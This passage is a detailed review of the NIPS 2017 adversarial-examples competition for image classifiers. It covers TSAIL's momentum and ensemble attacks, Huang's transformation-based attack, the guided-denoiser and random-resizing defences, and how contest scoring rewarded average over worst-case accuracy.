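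Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, blame the step size instead. In ordinary gradient ascent, the steps shrink near a maximum because the gradient does. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so each colour value keeps moving by the full α and may overshoot. Momentum makes the steps less erratic, since a sum of past gradients changes sign less often, but it does not make them smaller.

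When Tao, Dai and colleagues prevented each value's effective step size from growing, the success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 rose from 36.3% to 41.3%. Against the guided denoiser, TSAIL's own winning defence, it fell from 17.4% to 16.2%. They also tuned the overall step size, so the improvement may not come from the decay alone. The sign function can't be the only cause of poor transfer, because the 2017 L2 attack had no sign step and its plain iterative version still transferred badly, though that version did take steps of constant length.

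In the same experiments, I-FGSM did best against Inception v3 after only two steps, at 37.1%, and fell to 15.5% after twenty. Two steps without momentum did slightly better than ten steps with it, with a fifth as many gradient computations. For this pair of models, momentum seems mainly to have kept extra steps from weakening the attack.

This was not true in the original tests, where one step gave 28.2% on Inception v4 and ten steps with momentum gave 48.8%. The choice of surrogate probably explains some of the difference. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues covers a wider range of targets, again with examples made on ResNet-50 at a budget of 16. Its published averages include ResNet-50 itself, which makes the iterative attacks look stronger, so the last row here is a new average over the twelve models and defences that the attacker had not seen.

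| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| Guided denoiser | 8.8% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| Average of all twelve unseen targets | 28.7% | 21.7% | 33.1% |

MI-FGSM beats I-FGSM in all twelve tests, so that part of the 2017 result is very secure. Its average lead over single-step FGSM is 4.4 points, far less than the 20 points in the team's best-known comparison, and FGSM does better against one of the newer defences.

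The benchmark's strongest attack based on gradients alone is designed to find flat maxima, where the loss stays high if the image shifts a little. It averages 77.5% with the surrogate included, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM. Models with slightly different boundaries could plausibly all misclassify an image at a flat maximum, so Dong and colleagues were probably right that the kind of local maximum matters. But momentum by itself appears to be a rather weak way of finding a good one.

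## The model ensembles that won both attack tracks

With only one surrogate, momentum attacks fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on fewer than 16% of images. TSAIL therefore computed both of its contest attacks on several public networks at once. An attack follows the gradient of a single loss, so an attacker with several surrogates has to merge their outputs at some stage from the logits to the loss. *Discovering Adversarial Examples with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compares three ways of doing this.

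### Averaging logits, probabilities or losses

Suppose there are K surrogates, with weights wₖ that add up to 1. Network k computes the logits lₖ and gives the label y the probability pₖ(y). The attacker can average the logits, the probabilities or the finished losses:

$$J_{\text{logits}} = -\log\Big[\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k} w_k\, l_k\Big)\Big]_y, \qquad J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_{k} w_k\, p_k(y), \qquad J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_{k} w_k \log p_k(y)$$

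The attack then treats the merged loss as if it came from one network. Liu and colleagues averaged probabilities in their earlier work on ensembles.

The choice determines which surrogates dominate the gradient. For example, two equally weighted networks might give y probabilities of 5% and 80%. If their logits respond equally strongly to changes in the image, the first network supplies about 83% of the gradient when the attacker averages losses, but about 23% when the attacker averages probabilities.

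Which is better depends on the attack's goal. In a non-targeted attack, y is the true label and the network at 5% is already fooled, so averaging losses wastes most of the effort on it. In a targeted attack, y is the label the attacker wants and the network at 5% is the one not yet fooled, so averaging losses directs the effort to that network, while averaging probabilities neglects it.

With averaged logits, the ensemble makes one joint prediction. Each network then counts according to its weight, however close it is to being fooled, and Dong and colleagues credit the method's success to this equal treatment. Some algebra reveals another possible reason:

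$$J_{\text{logits}} = J_{\text{loss}} + \log \sum_{i} \prod_{k} p_k(i)^{w_k}$$

The sum runs over all categories i. The extra term is zero when the networks give identical probabilities and negative when they disagree. A non-targeted attack on averaged logits can therefore raise its loss by leading the surrogates to the same wrong answer. A shared mistake seems more likely to transfer than several separate ones.

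In the CVPR version of the paper, the team took four ordinary networks, left out one at a time and attacked the other three together, weighting them equally and using ten steps and a maximum perturbation of 16. The table gives the share of images that fooled the network left out.

| Hold-out model | Logits | Probabilities | Losses | Logits, without momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 72.1% |
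| Inception v4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% | 43.5% |

Averaging logits also did best on every hold-out model when the team used FGSM or I-FGSM, with one exception in the October preprint. There, three steps of I-FGSM on eight surrogates fooled VGG-16 on 62.4% of images with averaged losses and 61.2% with averaged logits. In the same test, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 was the hardest surrogate to fool. Averaged logits fooled it 88.0% of the time, averaged probabilities 84.1% and averaged losses 72.3%, as one would expect if averaging losses wastes effort on networks that are already fooled.

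FatFingers, a team of four that came third in the targeted track, compared only averaging losses with averaging probabilities, and preferred averaging losses. In their part of the contest report by Kurakin and colleagues, they note that J_loss is never smaller than J_prob, by Jensen's inequality. A targeted attack lowers the loss, so lowering J_loss also limits J_prob. In their tests, averaging losses generally hit the target more often for the same number of steps.

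The inequality gives no such guarantee for a non-targeted attack, which raises the loss. The CVPR tests were all non-targeted, and averaging probabilities transferred better than averaging losses in eleven of twelve comparisons. The teams' results are therefore compatible, but the ranking for non-targeted attacks is not settled, because averaging losses did better on both hold-out models in the three-step test from October.

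Averaging logits became common in later work. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) still adopts it for its "simplicity and effectiveness". *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) credits the Tsinghua team with averaging losses too, but FatFingers and Sangxia Huang averaged losses in their own contest entries.

### Getting past ensemble adversarial training

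The number of surrogates mattered more than how they were merged. With Inception v3 as the only surrogate, I-FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 22.8% of images, and momentum raised this to 48.8%. Adding Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-152 as surrogates raised the rates to 61.0% without momentum and 81.2% with it. The two extra surrogates helped more than momentum did, but they tripled the number of gradients to compute, whereas momentum adds almost no computation.

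Dong and colleagues then added the three ensemble-trained networks to the four ordinary ones. They left out one ensemble-trained network at a time and attacked the other six together, averaging their logits and using 20 steps and a budget of 16. Examples made with momentum fooled the left-out network on 37.6% and 40.3% of images for the two Inception v3 networks and 23.3% for the Inception ResNet v2. Without momentum the rates were about half that, at 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9%. Ensemble attacks could therefore get past ensemble adversarial training, though they still failed on most images.

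When either of the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks was held out as the target, the surrogates included the other, which has the same design and similar training. The ensemble had no similarly close match for the Inception ResNet v2, which may partly explain why that model resisted the attacks best.

### The non-targeted entry

TSAIL's non-targeted attack averages the logits of eight networks, all public:

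- four ordinary classifiers: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a ResNet;
- the three ensemble-trained networks;
- the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had hardened with single-step adversarial training in 2016.

The first seven models each have a weight of 1/7.25 (13.8%), and the last has 0.25/7.25 (3.4%). The attack takes ten steps with μ = 1. Kurakin and colleagues list the ResNet as ResNet-101, but the CVPR paper lists it as ResNet-152. ResNet-101 is probably right, because the preprint posted two weeks after the deadline also uses it.

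Berdibekov's tests of his median-filter defence show why an attacker would want both kinds of network. He made the examples with a different attack, a modified version of Carlini and Wagner's optimisation method, at a budget of 16. The last column shows the results with the filter placed in front of the released network.

| Surrogates | Inception v3 | Inception v4 (hold-out) | Released Inception ResNet v2 | Released network with filter |
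|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary networks | 100% | 80.6% | 23.8% | 30.6% |
| Four adversarially trained networks | 26.3% | 21.9% | 94.4% | 30.6% |
| Nine networks of both kinds | 99.4% | 62.5% | 95.0% | 39.4% |

Adversarial examples made on ordinary networks transferred poorly to adversarially trained ones, and vice versa. An attacker therefore needed both kinds to fool the ordinary classifiers as well as the released adversarially trained network, on which most of the defences were built. The median filter blocked more than half of the otherwise successful attacks, even when the attacker had a copy of the network behind it.

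### The targeted entry

Targeted examples hardly transferred between networks. FatFingers made them on one network at a time, tested them on others and found hit rates close to zero. TSAIL's members write in the contest report that they observed no transfer either, so they built their entry to attack "several commonly used white-box models", which they expected the defences to contain.

The team's later tests support this decision. With six surrogates and a budget of 48, three times the contest's maximum, momentum examples made an ordinary hold-out model output the chosen label on 11% to 18% of images. The rate stayed below 1% on ensemble-trained hold-out models, although the same examples nearly always succeeded on the surrogates. Dong and colleagues left targeted transfer to ensemble-trained models as an open problem.

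The entry also uses a different update from the non-targeted one:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)}{\mathrm{std}\big(\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)\big)}, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{Clip}_{[-2,2]}\big(\mathrm{round}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Here y is the target label, and the minus sign makes the attack lower the loss for it. The program divides each gradient by the standard deviation of its entries, adds it to the running sum and rounds the sum to whole numbers between −2 and 2. A colour value whose sum is 0.3 does not change, one at 0.9 moves by α, and one at 2.6 moves by 2α. The sign function would have moved all three by the same amount. As the sum grows over many steps, more colour values reach the limit of 2 and the steps become more like those of the sign function.

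TSAIL said only that the extra step sizes give the attack a larger space to search. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) later argued more fully for graded steps in *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks*. The sign function gives large and tiny gradient entries the same step size, so the overall step deviates from the gradient's direction. On an ensemble of three networks, the cosine similarity between the first step and the gradient was 0.64 with the sign function and 0.84 with their graded steps. They argue that this matters most for targeted attacks, which must reach the region of one particular label.

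The ensemble depends on the perturbation budget:

| Budget | Networks and weights | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Inception v3 (1/3), ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 (2/3) | 40 |
| 8 or more | Inception v3 (4/11), ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 (4/11), three adversarially trained Inception v3 networks (1/11 each) | 20 |

In the final, the team used the smaller ensemble only for batches with a budget of 4. Fooling five networks at once would have been hard with such small changes to an image, which may be why the team concentrated on two.

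### The final scores and Huang's rival attack

TSAIL won the non-targeted track by 2,514 points out of 525,000 trials, or about 24 images per defence. It won the targeted track by 17,555 points. The table gives the scores that Kurakin and colleagues published.

| | TSAIL | Huang | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted, average score | 0.7816 | 0.7769 | 0.3464 |
| Non-targeted, worst-case score | 0.1364 | 0.3412 | 0.0174 |
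| Targeted, average score | 0.4022 | 0.3688 | 0.1998 |

Huang, who was then at Sony Mobile Communications in Lund, used no momentum. His non-targeted attack was an iterative sign attack on seven networks, and it tried to fool them even after small random distortions of the image:

$$\max_{x^*} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[J\big(f_k(T_\theta(x^*)),\, \hat{y}\big)\Big]$$

Here fₖ is the k-th network and ŷ is the label that an available classifier gave the original photograph. The projective transformation T_θ has eight random parameters θ and can shift, rotate, stretch or tilt the image slightly, as if the camera had moved. 𝔼 is the average over these parameters. At each step, Huang's program added a little noise to the image, then estimated this average from a few random samples.

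Huang also saved time by changing the ensemble during the attack. The attack usually fooled undefended networks within three or four steps, and computing more gradients on them after that had little benefit. FatFingers used the same idea in their targeted attack, dropping a network from a step if its loss was already low enough.

Huang's rates of 63% and 58% on the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 hold-out models are well above the 37.6% and 40.3% for TSAIL's method, but the tests are not directly comparable. Huang used 18,000 photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly, so some of the errors on other networks would have happened without an attack. The Tsinghua test used only images that all seven networks classified correctly. On the other hand, Huang's ensemble had only one ensemble-trained network, compared with two in the Tsinghua ensemble.

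A comparison under equal conditions suggests that the transformations did help. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested random resizing and padding, which are simpler than Huang's transformations. Each attack targeted six networks at once and held out a seventh, with a budget of 15. Against the three ensemble-trained hold-out models, plain I-FGSM succeeded on 9% to 15% of images, momentum on 16% to 26%, and random resizing and padding without momentum on 30% to 36%.

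This is probably also why Huang had the better worst-case score. TSAIL's lowest result, 13.6%, matches the official figure that Xie and colleagues give for its attack on its own denoiser, so that was apparently the defence its attack fooled least often. Huang's attack fooled every scored defence on at least 34.1% of images, including, on this reading, the denoiser. TSAIL therefore scored at least 1,024 points fewer than Huang against its own defence and must have scored at least 3,538 more against the others combined.

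Random transformations sharply reduced the success of Huang's targeted attack, even on networks he had access to, because the examples still caused errors but usually produced some label other than the target. He turned the transformations off for the targeted track and concluded that his targeted attack "does not transfer well and is not robust".

### What momentum added

Xie and colleagues ran the winning non-targeted ensemble with and without momentum against the three best defences and three public networks. They followed the contest's procedure and used ResNet-152, as listed in the CVPR paper.

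| Target | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| TSAIL's denoiser | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Xie's random resizing and padding | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| Anil Thomas's defence, with several image transformations | 30.9% | 46.6% |
| Three public networks, average | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Average of all six targets | 62.4% | 66.4% |

Momentum made no useful difference against the bare networks, which were all among the surrogates. It helped considerably against two of the defences that added processing, and hardly at all against the denoiser. If the four-point gain held across the whole field, TSAIL would have scored about 74% without momentum and finished fifth or lower. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from six targets to 105 defences, but TSAIL won by only half a point, so momentum very likely decided first place.

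It contributed far less to the score. *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, by the fifth-placed entrant toshi-k, describes a basic iterative attack on three public networks: an ordinary Inception v3, the adversarially trained one and the released Inception ResNet v2. The attack ran for 15 steps without momentum and smoothed the gradient so that neighbouring pixels changed together. It scored 75.6%, 2.6 points behind TSAIL and more than twice the FGSM baseline. Its worst-case score was 33.2%, close to Huang's. Several steps on the right public networks were enough to come close to the winner, and the smoothing probably helped against defences that filtered the image.

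Some of TSAIL's advantage over Huang may also have come from wider coverage, since its surrogates included all three ensemble-trained networks and Huang's included only one. Berdibekov's defence, for example, combined several publicly available networks of this kind. Wider coverage would fit the scores, in which TSAIL was slightly ahead on average and Huang was ahead against the hardest defence.

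In the targeted track, the choice of networks must account for nearly all of the score. An attack that does not transfer can succeed on 40% of trials only if many defences contain the networks it was built on, or very similar ones. The lead of 3.3 points over Huang is harder to explain, because TSAIL's entry differed in its momentum, its graded steps and the heavy weight it gave to two networks, and the team reported no test that separates these effects.

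## The guided denoiser that won the defence track

TSAIL's defence cleans each image before passing it to public networks like those its attacks targeted. According to *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), each of the top four defences put a preprocessing step in front of one or more classifiers, which always included the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 that Tramèr and colleagues had released. TSAIL trained a neural network to do the cleaning, while the runner-up's random resizing and the fourth-placed team's median filter needed no training.

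### Why restoring the pixels was not enough

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, describe the method. The paper's authors are the six members of the contest team. They began with an ordinary denoiser, which takes an adversarial image x* and returns a cleaned image x̂. During training it learns to reduce the pixel-by-pixel difference between x̂ and the original photograph x:

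$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_1$$

The Tsinghua team's first design was an autoencoder, which compresses an image through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. This lost too much fine detail. Inception v3 correctly classified only 58.3% of unaltered photographs after they passed through the autoencoder, down from 76.7% without it.

They then switched to a U-net, a design that comes from medical imaging. Its first half has 14 convolutional layers in five blocks, and four of the blocks halve the width and height of their input. The second half restores the resolution in four stages. At each stage it combines the enlarged feature maps with those of the same size from the first half, so fine detail can bypass the narrow middle. The U-net D also estimates the noise instead of redrawing the whole picture, and the program subtracts the estimate:

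$$\hat{x} = x^* - D(x^*)$$

An output of zero leaves the image as it was, so the network only has to learn a small correction.

Liao and colleagues tested the denoisers on 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, with Inception v3 as the classifier. They made one set of adversarial examples with FGSM on Inception v3 and with four steps of I-FGSM on Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-50 together. They made the other set by running the same two methods on Inception v4, which was not used to train the denoiser. They call the first set "white-box", but acknowledge in a footnote that the correct term is "oblivious", because the attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the denoiser. Many attackers in the contest were in much the same position.

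The table gives the U-net's results. Distance is the average difference from the original photograph, in the paper's units.

| Images | Distance before denoising | Distance after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 0.0150 | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Inception v3 examples, ε = 4 | 0.0177 | 0.0140 | 14.5% | 20.0% |
| Inception v3 examples, ε = 16 | 0.0437 | 0.0164 | 14.4% | 13.8% |
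| Inception v4 examples, ε = 4 | 0.0176 | 0.0140 | 61.2% | 67.5% |
| Inception v4 examples, ε = 16 | 0.0451 | 0.0181 | 41.0% | 55.7% |

At ε = 16, the U-net removed more than 60% of the noise from the Inception v3 examples, but accuracy fell slightly. The autoencoder left those images more than twice as far from the originals, yet accuracy with it was 36.7%.

Distance in pixels is evidently a poor guide to what the classifier will do. After denoising, the unaltered photographs and the Inception v3 examples at ε = 4 are about equally far from the originals, but the classifier gets 75.3% of the photographs right and 20.0% of the adversarial examples. Part of the remaining difference in the adversarial images is presumably a weakened copy of the attack, and weakening the attack hardly helps, since Inception v3 without any defence does as badly at ε = 4 as at ε = 16.

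To see what happens inside the classifier, Liao and colleagues measured how far each layer's responses moved:

$$E_l = \frac{\lVert f_l(x_p) - f_l(x) \rVert}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert}$$

Here f_l(x) is the output of layer l for the original photograph and f_l(x_p) is its output for an altered version. The team averaged the result over 30 adversarial images. The pixel denoiser made the difference much smaller at the input, but the difference grew from layer to layer, and at the top it was close to that for untreated adversarial images. The team calls this the error amplification effect. Ordinary random noise produced a far smaller difference at the top. This fits the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, since random changes, unlike adversarial ones, mostly cancel out.

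### Training on the classifier's responses

The solution was to keep the U-net and change its loss. The guided denoiser learns to make the classifier respond to the cleaned image as it responds to the original:

$$L_{\text{guided}} = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

The classifier's parameters stay fixed. The gradient of this loss passes back through the classifier into the denoiser, so training penalises a pixel error according to its effect on layer l. Even a large error adds almost nothing to the loss if the classifier is insensitive to it.

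The team tried three versions:

- The feature-guided denoiser compares the outputs of the classifier's last convolutional layer.
- The logit-guided denoiser compares the logits.
- The class-label-guided denoiser drops the comparison and uses the classifier's ordinary classification loss on the cleaned image.

Only the class-label version needs to know what the photographs show. The other two learn from pairs of clean and adversarial images.

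For the paper's experiments, the team took 30,000 photographs from the ImageNet training set, 30 from each category. They applied seven attacks separately to each photograph, which gave 210,000 adversarial images. Four attacks used FGSM, one each against Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-50, and one against all three together. The other three used I-FGSM against all three networks, with two, four and eight steps. Each image's budget was a random whole number from 1 to 16.

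Training took 20 to 30 passes through this set on six graphics processors. The team reported that ensemble adversarial training of Inception v3 took about 200 passes through 1.2 million photographs, or roughly forty times as many images. This comparison slightly overstates the denoiser's advantage, because the denoiser needs a finished classifier to guide it, while adversarial training also produces the classifier.

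The next table compares the defences on the same test sets. Every row uses Inception v3, and the row for ensemble adversarial training gives results for one of Tramèr and colleagues' networks without a denoiser.

| Defence | Unaltered | v3 examples, ε = 4 | v3 examples, ε = 16 | v4 examples, ε = 4 | v4 examples, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
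| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature-guided | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit-guided | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Class-label-guided | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

All three guided denoisers beat ensemble adversarial training at both budgets, by about ten points or more at ε = 16. The team adopted the logit-guided version as its standard because it balanced accuracy on clean and adversarial images well.

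Oddly, the class-label version was more accurate on Inception v3 adversarial examples at ε = 4 than on unattacked photographs. This could be due to label leaking, in which adversarial noise contains a trace of the true label because the attacker used that label to compute it. A denoiser trained on labels could pick up the trace, and some of its accuracy would then be an artefact of the test. Liao and colleagues mention label leaking as a known weakness of FGSM but do not connect it with this result.

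The seven training attacks include both methods used to make the Inception v3 test examples, so this part of the test used new photographs but familiar attacks. In a supplement to the paper, Liao and colleagues describe a harder test, in which they attacked five networks together. Three of the five had not contributed to the training set in any form, and one of the five was the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. Against FGSM at ε = 16, the logit-guided denoiser kept 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for ensemble adversarial training. Against eight steps of I-FGSM, the accuracies were 59.4% and 59.3%.

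The supplement describes the overall result as a win "by a large margin", which is true only of the single-step attack. The best attacks in the contest took many steps on many networks, so the tie is the more relevant result. A denoiser trained on only these seven attacks might not have stood out in the contest.

### Other classifiers and unseen classes

The denoiser could protect a classifier it had not been trained with. The team put a logit-guided denoiser trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet. On the two test sets at ε = 16, the ResNet's accuracy rose from 38.4% to 71.7% and from 48.6% to 72.7%. A denoiser trained with the ResNet itself reached 72.9% and 74.6%.

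The denoiser also worked on kinds of objects it had not seen in training. The team trained a denoiser on 750 of the 1,000 categories and tested it on the other 250. Accuracy at ε = 16 was 65.7% on the Inception v3 examples and 72.2% on the Inception v4 examples, compared with 15.3% and 41.7% without a defence. The attack methods were again the same as in training, so the test supports only the conclusion that the denoiser had learned something about the noise that gradient-sign attacks produce, which looks much the same whatever the photograph shows.

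Combining the denoiser with adversarial training added little. When the team trained a logit-guided denoiser for the ensemble-trained Inception v3, the combination scored 72.5% and 72.1% at ε = 16, compared with 69.2% and 72.2% for the ordinary Inception v3 with its own denoiser. However, the Inception v3 examples differed between the two tests because each attack targeted the classifier in use.

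### Noise that helps the classifier

Liao and colleagues found that a guided denoiser's output was further from the original photograph, measured in pixels, than the adversarial image had been, so the denoiser does not really remove noise.

They compared the noise the attacker had added, x* − x, with the noise the denoiser subtracted, x* − x̂. A perfect denoiser would make the two equal at every pixel. They fitted a straight line through the values for each denoiser. The slope was below 1 for the pixel denoiser, meaning that it removed only part of the attack, and above 1 for the logit-guided denoiser, whose values were widely scattered around the line.

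The team concluded that the guided denoiser subtracts the adversarial pattern, as the strong correlation shows, and also adds a new pattern that makes the image easier to classify. They called it an "anti-adversarial transformer". In effect, the denoiser runs an attack in reverse, changing many pixels slightly to push the classifier towards the right answer. The new pattern's benefit to other classifiers would then be no more surprising than the transfer of adversarial examples.

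One might suspect that the low slope alone explains the pixel denoiser's failure. The team tested this by doubling the noise it subtracted:

| Denoiser | Unaltered | v3 examples, ε = 16 | v4 examples, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Pixel, correction doubled | 73.7% | 50.8% | 67.4% |
| Logit-guided | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

Doubling the correction closed about two thirds of the gap to the guided denoiser on the Inception v3 examples, and slightly more on the Inception v4 examples. A good deal of the guided loss's advantage therefore came from subtracting a large enough correction. Doubling also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 1.6 points. The guided denoiser was better on all of these images, so it must also have been more selective about what it changed.

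### The contest entry

TSAIL's submission differs from the version used in most of the paper's experiments. It uses four classifiers: the ensemble-trained Inception v3, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101. Each has its own feature-guided denoiser. The program averages the four sets of logits and predicts the class with the highest average.

A test in the supplement supports giving each classifier its own denoiser. With two classifiers and a denoiser for each, accuracy on the Inception v3 examples at ε = 16 was 73.4%. When the team averaged the outputs of the two denoisers and passed the result to both classifiers, accuracy dropped to 67.6%, below what either classifier achieved alone with its own denoiser. The patterns the two denoisers added probably interfered with each other.

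Kurakin and colleagues say the contest training set had 20,000 photographs, while the paper says 30,000. Both can be right, because the 30,000 were used in the paper's own experiments. For the contest, according to the supplement, the team used 15,000 photographs for training and 5,000 for validation. It made 14 versions of each, which for the training photographs happens to give 210,000 again.

The 14 versions consist of:

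- the unaltered photograph;
- the photograph with random noise, every value moved up or down by 16;
- FGSM on three different choices of networks;
- I-FGSM with two, four or eight steps on seven or eight networks, in five combinations;
- a four-step attack whose steps shrink from 0.4ε to 0.1ε;
- three adaptive attacks, which start with a cheap method and move on to stronger ones, up to 20 steps, until the image fools all eight networks.

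All the attacks used ε = 16, although the team could expect smaller budgets in the final. None used momentum.

The eight networks are the same ones TSAIL attacked in the non-targeted track. The denoisers had therefore trained on many images from attacks that were similar to the team's own but slightly weaker, which would explain why its momentum attack fooled its own defence on only about 14% of images.

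The overlap also appears in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (2019), which measured the accuracy of the top three defences against the top three attacks on 1,000 images from the contest.

| Defence | TSAIL's attack | Huang's attack | Third-placed attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 87.3% | 44.1% | 33.8% | 55.1% |
| Xie's team | 57.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 49.8% |
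| Anil Thomas | 54.7% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 47.8% |

TSAIL has the best average, but only because of its result against its own attack. Against the other two attacks it averages 39%, compared with 46% for Xie's team and 44% for Thomas. Two attacks are too few for a ranking, but they suggest that the denoiser did much better against the kind of noise it was trained on.

However, TSAIL's own attacks cannot have decided the defence track. TSAIL finished 21,489 points ahead of Xie's team, and its two attack entries covered a total of 10,000 adversarial images. Even if the denoiser had classified all of those correctly and Xie's defence none, TSAIL would still have won without them. Most of the lead must have come from the many weaker attacks in the contest. A large share of these were probably variations on FGSM and I-FGSM against the same public networks, much like the attacks used to train the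 denoiser.

The team published its code as TSAIL's *Guided-Denoise*, with the trained denoisers and the programs for both the guided and the pixel version.

### Random resizing and padding

The runner-up took a much cheaper approach. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarge each image from 299 pixels square to a random size of up to 330, then place it at a random position on a black square of 331. For an image of side r, there are (331 − r + 1)² possible positions. Over all the sizes, this gives

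$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (331 - r + 1)^2 = 12{,}528$$

different versions of the same picture. The classifier needs no retraining and loses little on unaltered photographs. On images that it had classified perfectly, the released Inception ResNet v2 still got 99.2% right.

The method relies on how precisely an iterative attack fits one network. The attack tunes each pixel to the weights that will act on it, so moving or stretching the picture breaks the match. Xie and colleagues showed that a shift of one pixel can be enough. They enlarged images to 330 pixels, which leaves four possible positions on a 331-pixel square, and ran Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack against an ordinary Inception v3 for three of them. Accuracy was 0.8% at those three positions and 70.2% at the fourth.

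The same shift weakened FGSM examples far less, raising accuracy only from 34.5% to 38.8% at a budget of 10. This is why Xie's team combined randomisation with an adversarially trained network, which already resisted single-step attacks. With the full range of sizes and positions, that combination had 94.3% accuracy on FGSM examples at a budget of 10 and 98.8% on Carlini and Wagner's.

The 98.8% is less impressive than it looks because the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that will fool the network. Its images therefore lie just on the wrong side of a boundary, and almost any disturbance may push them back. Attackers in the contest had no reason to keep their changes small and could make them as large as the rules allowed.

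Xie and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about the randomisation. Attacking all 12,528 versions together would take too long, so they attacked 21 that covered the range. Accuracy fell to 86.1% for the defence with the released network and to 62.9% for the one with an ordinary Inception v3.

But an attacker does not have to cover every version. Although Huang had never seen Xie's defence, the random distortions in his attack served a similar purpose. In the later test, his attack cut that defence to 28.3%, by far its worst result of the three. TSAIL's attack, which used no such distortions, left it at 57.3%.

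For the contest, Xie's team narrowed the range of sizes to 310–330 and flipped half the images from left to right. Averaging over 30 random versions made the predictions steadier but meant running the classifier 30 times. TSAIL ran four denoisers and four classifiers once each, which probably explains why its defence was the fastest of the top five.

### What the average rewarded

The scores and times here come from Kurakin and colleagues.

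| Rank | Defence | Average score | Worst-case score | Seconds per 100 images (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% | 51 |
| 2 | Xie's team | 92.4% | 25.2% | 126 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% | 97 |
| 4 | Berdibekov | 91.2% | 29.2% | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% | 129 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% | 17 |
| 56 | Released network alone | 77.3% | 1.9% | 17 |

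TSAIL won easily on average performance, making 39% fewer errors than Xie's team. Its worst-case performance was behind that of the next three defences and far behind that of Moraes. Ranking the top four by worst case exactly reverses their order.

This could happen because the score was an average over about 145 attacks. Failing completely against one of them took at most 0.7 points off a defence's score, while misclassifying one extra image in every hundred across all attacks took off a full point. A defence therefore gained more from being nearly perfect against ordinary attacks than it lost from an occasional collapse.

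Against the attack it handled worst, TSAIL's defence classified 592 of 5,000 images correctly, which lowered its overall score by only 0.6 points. It could have done as badly against five more attacks of average difficulty and still come first. Yet that one attack, out of about 145, caused 13% of the defence's errors.

Moraes's entry, by contrast, classified 2,679 images correctly against its hardest opponent but finished eight points behind TSAIL in average score. It took no longer to run than the released network alone, so it is very unlikely to have combined several large classifiers as TSAIL's entry did.

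The published tables do not identify the attack that beat TSAIL's defence. It can't have been the team's own non-targeted entry, which did poorly against this defence. One candidate is an attack with smoothed perturbations. Berdibekov reports that teams developed such attacks during the contest, and that they could fool defences like the median filter as much as 50% to 60% of the time. All 14 of TSAIL's training versions lack this smoothing, so its denoisers would have been poorly prepared for it.

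Kurakin and colleagues wrote that practical systems might reach a "reasonable level of robustness" when the attacker cannot see inside them, though they acknowledged that worst-case accuracy was lower. The worst-case accuracy of 11.8% is hard to reconcile with even this modest hope. That attack fooled the best defence in the contest on 88% of the photographs, although whoever built it had never seen the denoisers and could not send them any images. Athalye and Carlini (2018), who had full knowledge of the denoiser, reduced its accuracy to 0% in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*.

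## How the denoiser was broken in 2018, and what became of denoising defences

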